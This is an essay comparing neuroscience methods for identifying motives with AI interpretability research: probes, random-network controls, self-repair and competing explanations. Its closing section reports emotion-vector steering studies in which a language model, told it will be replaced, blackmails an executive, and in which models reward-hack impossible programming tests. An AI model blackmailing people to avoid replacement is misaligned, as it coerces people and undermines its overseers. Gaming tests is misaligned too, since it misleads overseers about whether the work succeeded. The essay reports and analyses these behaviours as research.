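Hein's group followed the same procedure. For each person, they subtracted the seven estimates for generous choices towards the baseline partner from the seven for generous choices towards the special partner. The seven differences are that person's coordinates in a seven-dimensional space. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, chosen to leave the widest gap between them while allowing some points on the wrong side. Like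 a probe, it classifies a new person by a weighted sum of the seven differences, with weights learned in training. They tested the classifier on each person after training it only on other people.

| Information the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven connectivity and input measures | 68.4% |
| The three measures with the largest weights | 77% |
| Average activity in the three regions | 55.2% |
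| Increase in generous choices over baseline | 41% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and only the first two results were clearly better. The three measures were the connections from the insula to the striatum, from the cingulate to the insula, and from the insula to the cingulate.

When the researchers also gave the classifier data on how generous each person had been to the baseline partner, its accuracy from choices alone rose from 41% to 64.2%, just short of statistical significance. This is probably because the empathy induction mainly affected people who had been selfish towards the baseline partner, while the reciprocity induction mainly affected people who were already generous. Adding the baseline connectivity estimates also raised the brain-based accuracy, to 83%.

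In a University of Zurich press release, Hein described the effect of the two motives on the interplay between brain regions as "so fundamentally different that it could be used to classify the motive". With an accuracy of 68.4%, the classification was wrong for about 11 of the 34 people, so "fundamentally" seems too strong.

### What the classifier learned to recognise

The classifier learned to distinguish between people who had watched a partner suffer and people whom a partner had rescued. Because participants were assigned to the inductions at random, a reliable brain difference between the groups would almost certainly be an effect of the inductions, but it would not have to be the motive for giving. The groups also had different memories of their partners, and probably different moods and expectations, any of which could have affected their brain activity during the money task.

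Participants in the reciprocity group liked the partner who had spared them more than they liked the baseline partner. The more they liked that partner, the stronger their connection from the insula to the striatum (a correlation of 0.59), which was the connection with the most weight in the classifier. The empathy group showed no such correlation. The connection may therefore reflect how people felt about someone who had been kind to them, whether or not they gave in order to return the kindness.

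Liking someone and wanting to repay them are different motives that would lead to different choices if the situation changed. If the experimenters had let some participants repay the favour in full before the money task, people who only wanted to settle a debt should have become less generous, while people who gave because they liked the partner should have kept giving as before.

The empathy label has a different weakness. On average, connectivity during generous choices did not clearly differ between the suffering partner and the baseline partner, so after the subtraction the empathy group's differences on those connections would be close to zero. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect the effects of being rescued and to label everyone else "empathy". If so, it would also give that label to someone who gave out of habit. Hein's group could have checked this by adding a third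 set of people who went through neither induction.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not distinguish Batson's concerned student from the distressed one, because Hein's group measured empathy by how bad participants felt.

An induction is still a better source of ground truth than asking people why they gave. But it establishes only what happened to a person beforehand, which is weaker than the knowledge AI researchers have when they deliberately train a goal into a model.

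### Thirty-four people and the best three measures

If we treat the 34 classifications as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 81% for an accuracy of 68.4%, and about 60% to 88% for an accuracy of 77%. The two results differ by about three correctly classified people.

The higher figure is probably also an overestimate. Hein's group ranked the seven measures by their weights in the classifier, added them one at a time in that order, and reported that accuracy was highest with the first three. They chose those three using the same 34 people on whom they reported the accuracy. Some of the measures will have had large weights because of chance patterns in this sample, and the same patterns raise the accuracy when it is tested on the same people.

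Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured how much this kind of selection can distort results. They tried to predict attention problems from brain connectivity in a dataset of several hundred people. When they selected the most useful connections from the training data alone, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01. When they let the test data influence the selection, it rose to 0.48. For age, which brain connectivity does predict, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The problem was generally worse in smaller samples.

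The inflation in Hein's study was probably much smaller, because chance can raise the result far less when choosing three measures out of seven than when choosing from all the connections in a brain. The 68.4% figure avoids this inflation because it used all seven measures, so it is the better estimate of how well the method worked.

### Attempts to follow it up

Repeating the classification on a new sample would show how much of the accuracy was luck, but no independent group appears to have done so. The closest follow-up came from Hein's own group. In *The neural computation of human prosocial choices in complex motivational states*, Saulin, Horn and colleagues (2022) induced both motives in the same people and analysed data from 33 women. Each woman met an empathy partner, a reciprocity partner, a partner who both suffered and did her favours, and a baseline partner.

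| Partner | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.7% |
| Reciprocity | 73.1% |
| Empathy | 77.0% |
| Both | 77.4% |

As in 2016, average brain activity during generous choices did not differ between the inductions. But this time behaviour did differ, and the women were significantly more generous after the empathy induction than after the reciprocity induction. Saulin and colleagues did not repeat the connectivity analysis. They predicted that having both motives would increase both patterns found in 2016, but left the test to future studies.

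Their results also show that an induced motive is a poor guide to why someone made a particular choice. The women chose the generous option about two-thirds of the time for the baseline partner, for whom no motive had been induced. If their ordinary reasons for giving still applied to the other partners, the empathy induction accounted for only about one in eight of the generous choices that followed it, and the reciprocity induction for about one in fourteen. Labelling every generous choice in the empathy condition "empathy" would then be wrong most of the time. Hein's group tried to remove the ordinary reasons by subtracting the baseline estimates, but that works only if the induced motive adds to the ordinary reasons without changing them.

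Other studies support parts of the approach without testing this classifier. In *Seeing and deciding to help*, helping, sharing and comforting produced similar average activity, but an exploratory analysis could tell them apart by their patterns of activity. This supports the idea that averages miss information, but the study compared different acts, while Hein's group wanted to separate motives for the same act. The review *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* lists several findings that link generosity to connectivity between brain regions, including between the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens after compassion training. These findings come from other tasks and mostly involve other connections.

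*The bright and dark sides of egoism* describes a reanalysis of 31 people who made generous choices after an empathy induction, with or without a money bonus for themselves. The anterior insula and cingulate were more active without the bonus, and an area linked to thinking about other minds was more active with it. This design compares selfish and unselfish reasons more directly. But participants knew about the bonus when they chose, so the difference could come from thinking about the money, whether or not it was their reason for giving.

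### Knowing and taking a risk

Experimenters can get firmer labels by classifying something they fully control, such as what a participant knows. American criminal law often punishes a person who knows she is carrying drugs more severely than one who is only aware of a risk that she might be. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tried to tell these two states apart using brain scans in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*.

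The researchers showed 40 people between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held "valuable content", and asked whether they would carry a randomly chosen one through a checkpoint. Participants who saw one suitcase knew they would be carrying the valuable content, while those who saw five had a 20% chance of carrying it. The researchers also told participants how likely a search was, half of them before they saw the suitcases and half afterwards.

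Among the 20 people who already knew the risk of a search, a classifier distinguished one suitcase from five with 71% accuracy. Among the other 20, who saw the same suitcases but did not yet know that risk, accuracy was 32%. Guessing would give 50%, so 32% is a strange result and suggests that estimates from groups this small can be unreliable. Even in the first group, the classifier could not reliably distinguish certainty from a 50% risk (55% accuracy).

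Participants who saw five suitcases had more to look at, and visual areas at the back of the brain helped the classifier recognise recklessness. But the classifier failed in the second group, who saw the same pictures, which suggests that the number of objects on the screen was not enough by itself for the classifier to succeed.

These labels are much more reliable than "empathy" or "reciprocity", because someone who agrees to carry the only suitcase must know what is in it. Vilares and colleagues point out that the classifier was "parasitic" on this commonsense judgment, since they needed to know the participants' states of mind before they could train it. They also warn that the same brain pattern could occur in situations that have nothing to do with the law. The classifier also detected a belief about the suitcase rather than a motive for carrying it.

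### When one motive is rare

Hein's two groups were almost the same size. Outside the laboratory, one motive may be much more common than another, and by Bayes' theorem this changes the probability that a classifier's result is correct.

Suppose that a charity has 1,000 donors. Of these, 100 give to repay past kindness and 900 give out of empathy. The charity somehow scans them all with a test that is right 77% of the time for both motives. These are the results:

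| | Test reads "reciprocity" | Test reads "empathy" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 donors who give from reciprocity | 77 | 23 |
| 900 donors who give from empathy | 207 | 693 |

The test classifies 284 donors as giving out of reciprocity, but only 77 of them do, so about 27% of these classifications are correct. In a sample like Hein's, where 16 of 34 people were in the reciprocity group, about 75% would be correct.

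The reading is still evidence, since it raises the probability of reciprocity from 10% to 27%. But the charity would classify more donors correctly by scanning nobody and assuming that every donor gives out of empathy, which would be right 90% of the time. The test would need to be 90% accurate for a "reciprocity" reading to be as likely to be right as wrong.

This example favours the test, because it assumes that the 77% figure would hold for donors who had never been through an induction and that nobody gives for a third reason. The test would still give one of its two labels to a donor who wanted to impress the neighbours.

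### Changing how much there is to share

Some motives were rare in one experiment where people chose for their own reasons. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) studied why people return money to someone who has trusted them. They may do so from inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal shares, or from guilt aversion, which *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* describes as trying to avoid the bad feeling of disappointing someone's expectations. In an ordinary trust game, both motives lead people to return the same amount.

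The team separated them by giving the two players different information. An investor starts with ten tokens and sends some of them to the participant. The investor believes that the experimenter always multiplies them by four. The participant knows that the multiplier is sometimes two and sometimes six, and that the investor has no idea of this. If the investor sends all ten tokens and expects half of the result back, this is what each strategy predicts, along with how many of the 57 participants the team assigned to it:

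| Strategy | Returns at ×2 (has 20) | Returns at ×4 (has 40) | Returns at ×6 (has 60) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The opportunists followed whichever of the two moral rules cost them less. To place people who fell between the strategies, the team used a formula for how much a participant values returning a given amount:

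*U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)*

*Payoff* is the share of the tokens that the participant keeps, *guilt* measures how far the return falls short of what the investor expects, and *inequity* measures how uneven the final split is. A greedier person has a higher *Θ*. Because the formula subtracts only the smaller of the two penalties, a person with a *Φ* of zero can avoid both by satisfying either rule, as an opportunist does. People with a negative *Φ* lean towards always avoiding guilt, and those with a positive *Φ* lean towards always avoiding inequity. On average, the formula's predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in choices that the team had left out when fitting it.

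These labels are based entirely on what people did when the situation changed, which is also how Frank found out about Suzie and the concert. The team found a very similar mix of strategies in 102 people who played the game without being scanned.

In the ×4 trials, all three moral strategies lead to the same return, so the choices in those trials can't distinguish them. But the scans showed that people with similar strategies had more similar patterns of activity in 27 of the 200 brain areas that the team compared. The guilt-averse and inequity-averse groups both used the anterior insula, but their patterns of activity there differed.

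People chose their own strategies, so those who shared a strategy may also have been alike in other ways that affected their brain activity. The opportunists help check for this because each of them switched between rules. In 19 of the 21, the pattern of brain activity was relatively closer to the guilt-averse group's in the ×6 trials and to the inequity-averse group's in the ×2 trials, as the team had predicted. This is better evidence than Hein's that brain activity differs with the reason for an identical choice, although the guilt-averse pattern came from only five people. In the areas specific to guilt aversion, the opportunists resembled the guilt-averse group in both kinds of trial, only slightly more at ×6. They also had three times as many tokens to divide at ×6 as at ×2, which could have changed their brain activity for reasons unrelated to motive.

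Guilt aversion motivated only 9% of participants, so if a scan were right 77% of the time, about a quarter of the people it flagged as guilt-averse would actually be so. Observing how much participants returned at the ×2 and ×6 multipliers would be cheaper and more accurate.

The behavioural labels have limits too. The five guilt-averse participants did not score clearly higher than the others on a guilt-proneness questionnaire, though five people are too few to show much. "Guilt aversion" is mainly a name for a pattern of choices. Someone who returns 20 tokens every time may be trying to avoid feeling guilty, or may think that people should get what they were led to expect.

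## Which limits of brain research carry over to neural networks

Hein's group scanned 34 people, estimated nerve activity from blood flow, and did not silence any brain region to check the connections in its model. AI researchers can avoid all three limits. They can record every activation in a network, change any of them exactly, and run the same text with and without the change. They can also collect large samples easily. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured the effect of replacing the output of small parts of a network, one at a time, across a million tokens of text, which is far more data than a lesion study could collect.

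Better access mainly reduces random error. It helps less when researchers measure something other than what they make claims about, or when several explanations fit the same data. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that brain research and network research face many of the same obstacles because they have similar goals, concepts and methods.

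### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

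With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Noise in neighbouring voxels is also correlated, so false positives tend to cluster and can look like an active brain region. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much more lenient thresholds. In a fuller version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the fMRI studies they checked in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 had not made this correction.

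*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Researchers applied probes, searches for circuits (small sub-networks that carry out a task) and other popular methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still obtained plausible explanations. Correcting for the number of tests removed the false signals from the salmon scan, but it is often not enough for neural networks, because even a random network's activations contain information about the text it receives.

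### A probe tested on random networks

One experiment in the paper shows how this happens. The researchers gave film reviews to BERT, an early language model, and averaged its activations over each review. They trained a probe on each layer to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, which would usually count as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

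The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. To compare the trained network with the random ones, they calculated

*p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)*

where *n* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number on which the probe did at least as well as on the trained network. If five of the 100 random networks had matched BERT, *p* would be 6/101, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none had, it would be about 0.01. For sentiment, no layer of the trained network was clearly better than the random ones, although the later layers came closer. The paper reports the same test for two other kinds of information:

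| What the probe had to read | Better than guessing | Better than random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | Every layer | No layer |
| Part of speech of a word (BERT) | Every layer | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia-160m) | Every layer | Clearly so by the last layers |

A random network can do this well because it still turns each word into its own vector. The average of those vectors depends on which words are in the review, so a probe can learn that "awful" and "boring" go with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT has learned something about sentiment, though it may well have.

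A probe for deception also needs to be checked against networks with random weights. If the deceptive texts used to train the probe contain words such as "secretly" more often than the honest texts do, a random network's activations will separate the two sets too. A probe that scored 90% on the trained network and 88% on random ones would mostly have measured the difference in vocabulary.

The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis of this kind. One option is to compare the trained network with one whose weights are completely random. Another, which the researchers used for the locations of places, is to keep the trained word vectors and randomise the later layers, which tests whether the information was already in the words. A partly trained network can show when in training the information appeared. The paper also recommends reporting how much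 a result varies with the texts, the random starting point and the choices in the analysis. None of this need take much computation, since 20 random networks are enough to bring *p* below 0.05.

Researchers can compare a trained neural network with a random one that has the same architecture. Brain researchers have no such control, since Hein's group could not have scanned people with normal anatomy who had never learned anything. But a better result from the trained network is still only weak evidence of a motive, because a network can learn to represent something without using it.

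### What a network contains and what it uses

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information that a researcher can decode from a system and information that the system uses. The two also differed in Weiskopf's example of the visual pathway, where only part of the brain activity that revealed whether a picture showed something animate was related to people's responses. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings that language models represent some grammatical properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy for a property is a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on that property.

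Suppose a chatbot praises a poor essay, and a probe finds that its activations contain the information that criticism would upset the student. The network might use this information to decide whether to praise the essay, use it only to choose a gentle tone, or not use it at all. To find out, a researcher could remove the information and see whether the praise stops.

If the praise does stop, the information is causally relevant. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from its causal role, meaning what it contributes to the computation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of why the difference matters. Yavuz asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and looked for neurons (units that each output a single number) that affected its choice. Setting twelve of these neurons to zero reduced the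 model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. This result shows that the twelve neurons were causally relevant, but it doesn't establish that they stored knowledge about capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The neurons had produced nearly the same values whatever the question. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but there was no sign that it carried information specific to Paris.

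The vmPFC studies have a similar gap. Damage made patients less willing to work for a stranger, but this could be because effort became more unpleasant or because the stranger's money mattered less to them. Researchers can't replace the activity in a patient's vmPFC with activity from another trial to find out which. They can do this in a neural network with a few lines of code, so better access helps here if they run the control.

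### Songbirds and self-repair

Removing a part can also mislead because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a 2015 study of zebra finches by Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. The team studied Nif, a small brain region that sends signals to HVC, another region, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, adult birds soon sang again, but their songs resembled the babble of young birds. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds began singing again two days later with songs much like their old ones.

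If Nif produced the song, destroying it should have been at least as harmful to the song as silencing it. The team therefore recorded from HVC in four birds while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped immediately and then recovered, and by the second day the song had returned to its earlier form. HVC could function without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Temporarily silencing Nif had made it look more important for the song than it was.

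Lesion studies can underestimate what a brain region normally does. Most of Lockwood's patients were tested at least two years after their bleed. If other regions had taken over some of the vmPFC's work by then, the study would have missed part of what the vmPFC normally does.

Networks can compensate too, and they do it at once. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda studied smaller parts, called attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They first measured how much a head directly raised the score of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the score. If replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2,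 later parts of the network must have made up the other 0.3:

*self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3*

Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the score was higher than before. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales the vector before the model computes its output. Removing a head's contribution tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left.

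The network's weights stay the same, so this is a different process from the finches' recovery. It also tends to hide what a component does, whereas silencing Nif made its role look larger than it was. If a researcher ablated a component and the chatbot's praise continued, the component might still have contributed to the praise before the ablation.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem in neural networks because they have better access to them. Rushing and Nanda changed a head while holding the later parts of the network at their original values, which showed how much of the repair came from the rescaling alone. Otchy's team could not hold HVC's activity constant while silencing Nif.

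### When several explanations fit

An explanation is non-identifiable if the available evidence cannot distinguish it from incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a network that receives a 0 or a 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1.

A researcher who switches off B finds that the output is still correct and may conclude that A produces it, while one who switches off A may conclude the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Researchers can instead set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. The same test on B gives the same result, so the network must use both.

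In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish between competing explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two layers of three neurons so that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many circuits reproduced this behaviour perfectly. More than one algorithm got a perfect score on the standard causal test, and the same algorithm could be located in several places in one network.

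Larger models have the same problem. Yavuz asked three language models questions that take two steps to answer. To reach the answer Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, a model first had to identify the film's main character, Simba. Yavuz then copied in the values that twelve neurons had on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which usually made a model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have mistaken it for the only mechanism.

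It is unclear how much it matters that a network can have several circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but concluded that they did the same thing, much as different structures in an animal can serve one function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not interchangeable, and that evidence about circuits did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

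Some researchers doubt that a single correct explanation is needed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists describe the same animal in terms of molecules, cells or organs, depending on what they want to know. They think there may be no one true way to divide a network into parts, which is reasonable when the question is *where* something happens. If two sets of neurons both carry information about the student's feelings, it may not matter which a researcher calls the mechanism.

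Motives are different, because two explanations that fit everything observed so far can predict different acts later. The chatbot might praise the essay to spare the student's feelings or to get a good rating. Both explanations fit as long as praise serves both aims, just as Suzie's friendliness fitted two explanations until the concert tickets arrived. More recordings of the same situation, however exact, won't show which is right. Researchers would have to find or create a situation in which the student would welcome criticism but the rating still depended on praise.

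### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Human brains share an evolved anatomy. The vmPFC is in roughly the same place in everyone, so Poldrack could pool thousands of studies to map how often each region is active. But if engineers train the same kind of network twice from different random starting points, a given neuron in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Researchers avoid this problem when they study exact copies of one network, but they still have it when they move to another network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms networks use are sometimes more stable than the parts that carry them out, so findings about algorithms may be easier to pool.

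People also have known biological drives. They get hungry, avoid pain and dislike being rejected, so a psychologist like Batson can list the likely motives for an act before designing an experiment. A language model has no such drives. Engineers know what its training rewarded, such as predicting the next token or giving answers that people rate highly, but the model may not have either as its goal. A list of its possible motives is therefore less likely to include the right one.

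Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that models may use distinctions that people have no concept for. Part of their argument is mathematical. There are more ways to divide up a network's internal states than there are finite descriptions in any human language, so some divisions must be indescribable. But that is true of any system with a continuous range of states, and it doesn't show that a trained network uses any of the indescribable divisions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether networks do.

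One reason to expect human concepts to fit language models is that the models learn from human text, which is full of people acting out of guilt, ambition and love. Pierucci and colleagues describe a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that a model first learns to simulate many characters from this text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If that is right, ordinary psychological terms may describe the assistant's goals fairly well. On a rival view, an underlying system plays the role of the assistant, and its own goals could be quite unlike a person's.

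A language model has to represent the motives of the people it reads and writes about, so a probe for revenge might respond to a character in a story, to something the user said, or to a goal guiding the model's own answer. Brain researchers face a milder form of this problem. Krishnan's team could separate felt pain from observed pain by applying heat to a volunteer's arm. Researchers have no equally simple way to give a language model a motive of its own and compare it with one the model has only read about.

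### Is neuroscience a good guide?

The best argument for learning from neuroscience is that AI researchers have already repeated some of its history. Hu and colleagues describe how early neuroscientists found single cells that responded to faces and thought these cells explained how the brain recognises objects. Later work showed that much of the information was spread across many cells, and that knowing a cell was involved did not reveal what it computed. Researchers studying image-recognition networks later found single neurons that responded to particular objects, and then discovered that how selective a neuron was did not reliably indicate how much it mattered for the task.

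Vilas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from large projects to map the brain's connections. A map does not show what the connections are for, although supporters expected that a detailed enough one would reveal how the brain produces thought. Likewise, a complete record of a neural network's activations does not show what the activations are for.

The case against using brain research as a guide to neural networks is that much of neuroscience was shaped by poor access to the brain. Brain researchers average over people, use blood flow to estimate brain activity, and study whatever damage a stroke happens to leave. AI researchers have no reason to copy methods designed around those restrictions. The most useful warnings, about chance findings and untested alternative explanations, are general statistical ones that AI researchers could equally have learned from psychology. Neuroscientists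 also haven't solved the problem of identifying motives, so they have no proven method to pass on.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a different objection to the comparison. Responding to hopes for an "MRI for AI", it points out that an MRI scan can link brain areas to certain tasks but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. It compares explaining a network neuron by neuron to forecasting the weather by following every molecule, and recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead. Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism can be described at any level, so looking for mechanisms does not require studying the smallest parts. Studying larger patterns also doesn't avoid the difficulties above, since most probes and steering directions are already patterns across many neurons.

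Neuroscience therefore seems more useful for checking an inference about a network than for deciding where in the network to look. Williams and colleagues also draw the lesson from neuroscience that an internal part explains something only once researchers have shown what it contributes to behaviour.

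## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The language model study closest to the brain research on empathy and distress comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, then steered the model along those directions to see whether its choices changed.

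### From stories to vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. That made 205,200 stories. The team ran them back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *m* is the average for one emotion and *M* the average across all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

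*v = m − M*

Subtracting *M* removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so topic differences should largely cancel out too.

To reduce other confounds, the team recorded activations on transcripts with no emotional content and found the main directions of variation that together accounted for half of the variance. They removed those directions from every emotion vector. This removes features that vary a lot in unemotional text, but not features that differ between one kind of emotional story and another. Stories about desperate people, for example, probably mention debts and deadlines often. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to produce the word "bankrupt", as well as "desperate" and "urgent".

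The team next tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents and confirmed that each activated strongly on passages illustrating its emotion. In a more demanding test, they changed only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of the "calm" vector fell. Differences in vocabulary can't explain this result, because the wording stayed the same.

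The vectors were also arranged much as people arrange emotions. The direction in which they differed most matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.81), and the next matched ratings of how intense it is (0.66). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on a Google model that had not been trained as an assistant, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. The intensity correlation appeared only with all 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models and also recovered pleasantness well. The results for intensity depended on which model had written the stories. Correlations were at most 0.21 for one set of stories and up to 0.45 for the other.

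Some of this structure needs no sophisticated processing. In Hollowell's model, the correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48 in the word vectors, before the first layer. Sofroniew and colleagues expected something like this and treated the arrangement as a sanity check. The Tylenol result is better evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 infers which emotion fits a situation.

### Choosing between activities

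To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from every pair, in both orders. They used its 4,032 answers to calculate an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

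They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured each vector's activation on the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Correlations this strong across 64 activities are very unlikely to be chance, even among 171 vectors. But the "hostile" vector might simply respond to descriptions of crimes, which the model has been trained to refuse to help with.

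To test this, the team steered half of the activities by adding a vector to the activations on the words describing them, left the other half alone, and repeated the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across the 35 vectors the team tested, the more strongly a vector had correlated with preference beforehand, the more steering with it changed the scores (a correlation of 0.85).

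This is much better evidence of influence than any of the brain scans provided, because strengthening a mere marker would not change the model's preferences. It is less clear whether the steering made the model more inclined towards an activity or worked like rewriting the description, so that the model was in effect choosing whether to format data *blissfully*. The model also only had to state a preference, which may be a poor guide to what it would do, as EVR's answers to moral questions were to his conduct.

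### Blackmail and cheating

The later experiments measured what the model did in simulated situations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed someone 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios.

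*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate to 72% and steering with "calm" reduced it to zero. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same figures but attributes the 72% to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. The experiment used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

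Other vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

In a second set of scenarios, the model had programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It could still pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In one example, activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, and steering with the "calm" vector made it less common.

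When the team weakened the "calm" representation, the model cheated and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

### Desperation or a desperate situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track kinds of situation instead of emotions. People use the language of desperation to describe having no good options, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also pick up a representation of having no good options. On this view, the desperation signal falls after a successful cheat because the model now has a way forward, and steering with "desperate" works because it partly reproduces the representation of having no good options, which is what drives the cheating.

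Peiris supports this with results from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. This argument seems unconvincing, because people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe to be right. Desperation could also have caused the cheating even though the model's writing was composed, since a desperate person can write calmly.

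The more basic criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the method can't separate an emotion from the circumstances that usually produce it. It starts from 171 emotion words, so it will find whatever accompanies those words in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors.

One later experiment bears directly on this. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used the same method to build a vector for a task going badly. Their 1,774 stories were about 50 everyday tasks and contained no cheating, and the team had told the models that wrote them to avoid emotional words. In Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the words this vector promoted were mostly about failed attempts and being unable to do something. These are the rates of cheating on a programming task with contradictory tests:

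| Amount of the vector subtracted (share of the activations' typical size) | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

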